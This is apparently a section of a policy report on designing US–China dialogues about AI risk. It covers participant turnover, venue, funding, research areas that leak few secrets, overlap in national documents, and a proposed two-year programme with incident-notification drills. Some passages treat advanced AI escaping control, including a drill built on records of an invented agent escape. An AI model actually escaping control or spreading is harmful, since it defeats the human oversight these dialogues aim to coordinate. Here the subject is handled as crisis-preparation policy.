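When people leave a contact group, it loses acquaintances between the two sides faster than it loses members. A group of six Americans and six Chinese who all know each other has 36 pairs with one person from each country. If two people leave on each side, the group loses a third of its members but more than half of those pairs, leaving 16.

Founders Pledge therefore favours paying for the same people to meet over several years. R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in one Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security, also stresses sustained contact in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). The official channel was less durable. The Asia Society notes that neither the Geneva talks nor Center's post at the State Department survived the change of administration.

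Members of a fixed group get older, lose touch with current systems and may all be asleep when something happens. Guest and colleagues see a trade-off between building strong relationships and building more of them, and don't recommend how often members should be replaced. For emergencies, a small permanent group with trained deputies seems better than either extreme.

### Where to meet, and what to publish

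Meeting in a third country and inviting its experts are separate choices. Guest and colleagues recommend meeting somewhere fairly neutral, such as Singapore or Switzerland, which would also avoid American visa limits. They think participants from other countries would make the meeting feel less like a contest. But of the ten countries that publish the most AI research, all except the United States, China and India are clear American allies, so the Chinese participants could feel outnumbered. MacCarthy and Schonander would start with two countries and perhaps add others later.

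Engineers will admit mistakes more readily in private. Guest and colleagues recommend publishing a summary and using the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Secrecy can look suspicious, though. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 Asilomar conference on the risks of genetic engineering, thought that inviting journalists had made its recommendations more legitimate. It makes sense to publish definitions and notice forms, because the person who needs them in a crisis may never have attended a meeting. Accounts of companies' failures can stay private.

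### Who pays

Founders Pledge says a dialogue session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000. It thinks good hotels, business-class flights and evening drinks can be worth the money, because organisers and participants say much of the real progress happens at the bar.

Private money has helped the Brookings–Tsinghua talks outlast political quarrels, but a donor's reputation can hurt such talks. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because it took a lot of money from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom many Americans considered sympathetic to communism. Soviet and East German intelligence also secretly funded Western peace groups. Founders Pledge suggests looking for funders in neutral countries or combining several funders, which makes it harder to accuse one donor of buying influence.

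### How ambitious should the talks be?

The four proposals differ in what they want talks to achieve as well as in who should attend.

| Proposal | Main participants | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Guest and colleagues | Private technical experts, perhaps from several countries | A shared understanding of how advanced AI could escape control |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Senior officials and agency experts from two countries | A regular exchange of practices, without bargaining |
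| Kimmel | Officials, with advice from companies and scientists | One working group that begins with information and moves on to cooperation |
| Asia Society | Model testers, diplomats and security officials | Technical channels, political oversight and a few narrow agreements |

MacCarthy and Schonander want each country to adopt safety measures on their merits, whatever the other country does. They would leave three topics off the agenda: export controls, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China to restrict its open models. In July 2026 they thought a formal crisis mechanism was too much to hope for in the next phase, but that the two governments might promise to contact each other about urgent developments. Two months later the governments announced an incident channel.

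Their caution about bargaining is still sensible. Kimmel recalls that in 2015 the two governments agreed not to steal companies' secrets "with the intent of" giving their own firms an advantage, but neither trusted the other to judge intent. The proposed exchange would work for testing methods, which each country can adopt separately. It would not be enough for an incident notice, because the sender and receiver have to use the same form. Governments would have to negotiate that form, but they could limit it to facts and leave out intent.

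### Which research gives little away?

Bucknall and colleagues, the Oxford-led team, considered four ways joint safety research could harm a participating country. It could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give a rival the chance to commit sabotage. They then assessed four areas of research.

| Area | Example | What could go wrong | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
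| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors learn about a site's security, or a rival hides a flaw in the equipment | Less challenging |
| Protocols | Writing a common definition of an AI incident | A government promotes standards that favour its own companies | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | Sharing computers or testing software | A rival tampers with it or uses it to build stronger systems | More challenging |
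| Evaluations | Testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack | Testers reveal secrets or ways to get more out of a model | More challenging |

Verification suits this kind of cooperation because it usually checks a claim that the other side has already heard. Evaluations often reveal something new. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers have to get its best performance, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its own models. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" helps testers, but it also improves many models' performance in ordinary use. Protocols mostly put existing knowledge into an agreed form, so writing them needn't reveal secrets.

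Bucknall and colleagues don't rule out cooperation in the two harder areas. They assessed the dangers of cooperation but did not try to measure its benefits. For crisis preparation, the main benefit of joint testing is practice using each other's terms. Testing how often a downloadable model makes things up would give engineers much of that practice while revealing little about national security.

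### Which worries do the governments share?

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, standards and company papers. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed and judged how closely the two countries agreed.

American and Chinese documents agreed strongly on the risks of unreliable systems and of users not knowing enough about the systems they deal with. They agreed moderately on weapons-related and other dangerous abilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, and models that fail in unusual conditions, and weakly on privacy. Both countries wanted to test models before release, but the American documents put more emphasis on dangerous abilities and the Chinese ones on forbidden content.

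Siddiqui and colleagues would have officials discuss national security tests and how to keep powerful models from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies would work on reliability, companies would work on labelling AI-generated material, and Track 2 groups would try out newer ideas, such as using AI to test other AI.

The 2025 study used documents collected in April 2024, and many of the American passages came from an order by President Biden that has since been rescinded. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee removed a reference to chemical and biological weapons from one of its drafts. But version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers both weapons misuse and loss of control, and grades risks by severity, according to the Asia Society's analysis. The overlap on emergencies is therefore probably greater now than the 2025 study found.

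Kimmel asked seven former officials and six people involved in Track 2 talks or AI safety to score twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. The former officials gave only two topics a better-than-even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. Weapons misuse, biosecurity controls, non-state actors and nuclear risk had the highest combined scores for feasibility and value. The 13 respondents were Kimmel's contacts and people those contacts recommended, so the results are suggestive at best.

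Bucknall and colleagues would expect joint testing to reveal secrets on the topics that the former officials and safety experts valued most. For example, American nuclear specialists have tested Anthropic's models under top-secret conditions since 2024. They could tell Chinese colleagues how they organise these tests, but could hardly share the questions they ask the models. Incident procedures are easier to share, and both governments have already promised a channel that needs them.

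### A two-year programme

Suppose the two governments allow a programme with six members from each country, starting in January 2027. Each side sends two officials, one from the office that answers the incident channel and one who can reach the minister or vice-premier responsible. It also sends two people from institutes that test models and two engineers from companies that build AI agents. Every member has a deputy. Singapore hosts the meetings and keeps the scores but has no vote. Four meetings at Founders Pledge's prices would cost private foundations between $400,000 and $1.2 million, not counting members' time.

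**The first joint task** needs no secrets and no model. Each side reads the same 40 invented incidents and decides separately which ones it would report to the other government. Suppose each side would report 20 of them, and the two sides make the same decision in 28 cases, or 70%. If they had decided at random, they would have agreed about half the time. A standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, allows for this:

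(0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The members then argue about the 12 cases on which they disagreed, write a rule for reporting and a one-page notice form, and try again with 40 new incidents. If each side again reports half and they now agree on 36, the score rises to 0.80. The incidents have to be new because the members might otherwise remember the answers.

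Next, the engineers in each country run the same downloadable agent on isolated computers. They use the agent's records to write notices to each other, and find out which details the form left out.

**The notification drill** takes place once a year, with one call in each direction. DefenseScoop (2024) describes a US–China Track 2 dialogue that used role-play between invented countries called Green-Land and Blue-Land. In one scenario, a weapon hit an aircraft and killed the other country's pilot. A former American official said that such exercises took the Chinese participants "from principles to practice". An AI drill could work like this:

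1. Singapore chooses a random hour within an agreed fortnight and gives a company engineer the records of an invented escape. Every message carries the word "exercise" in both languages.
2. The engineer alerts the duty officer at home, who sends a notice to the other country.
3. The officer who receives it finds an engineer to question the sender directly.
4. The receiving side decides what it would disconnect and asks a senior official for approval.
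5. Both sides separately answer the same ten questions about what the notice meant, such as whether the agent can still spread.

In the second year, Singapore puts a false detail in the records to see whether the receiving engineers check before they rely on it.

The drill can't show whether leaders would let anyone answer during a real dispute. Years of test calls on the military hotline didn't show that either. The programme should therefore ask both governments for advance written permission for duty officers to take technical calls during a dispute. A government could still break its word, but an officer who took a call could at least cite the permission.

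**Preparing successors** is easier while the people they will replace are still in their jobs. Each deputy takes part in a drill within the first year, and anyone who leaves phones their counterparts to introduce a successor. The programme would end in December 2028, weeks before a new American president takes office. Most of the American members should therefore be career officials or people from outside government, who are more likely to stay in their jobs.

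Success should be measured by what members can do in an emergency. The number of meetings and how much participants enjoyed them are weak evidence of that ability.

| Measure | Target by the end of the second year |
|---|---|
| Time from the first alert to a call with an engineer who can answer questions | Under one hour in both directions |
| Questions about a test notice that both sides answer in the same way | At least nine out of ten |
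| Agreement on which new incidents to report | A score of 0.80 |
| Deputies who have taken part in a drill | All 12 |
| Test calls answered in the month after a serious diplomatic dispute | All of them |

The one-hour target comes from the hypothetical emergency, in which State A calls at seven and State B's ministers want an answer by noon. If B finds the right engineer in one hour instead of three, it has four hours to check what A says instead of two.

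Two drills would produce only four timings, so one lucky call could make the programme look successful. A short test call at a random hour each month would add 24 more timings over two years at almost no cost. If a government still hasn't let its own duty officer take part by then, the foundations should stop describing the programme as crisis preparation, though it might still be worth funding as research.
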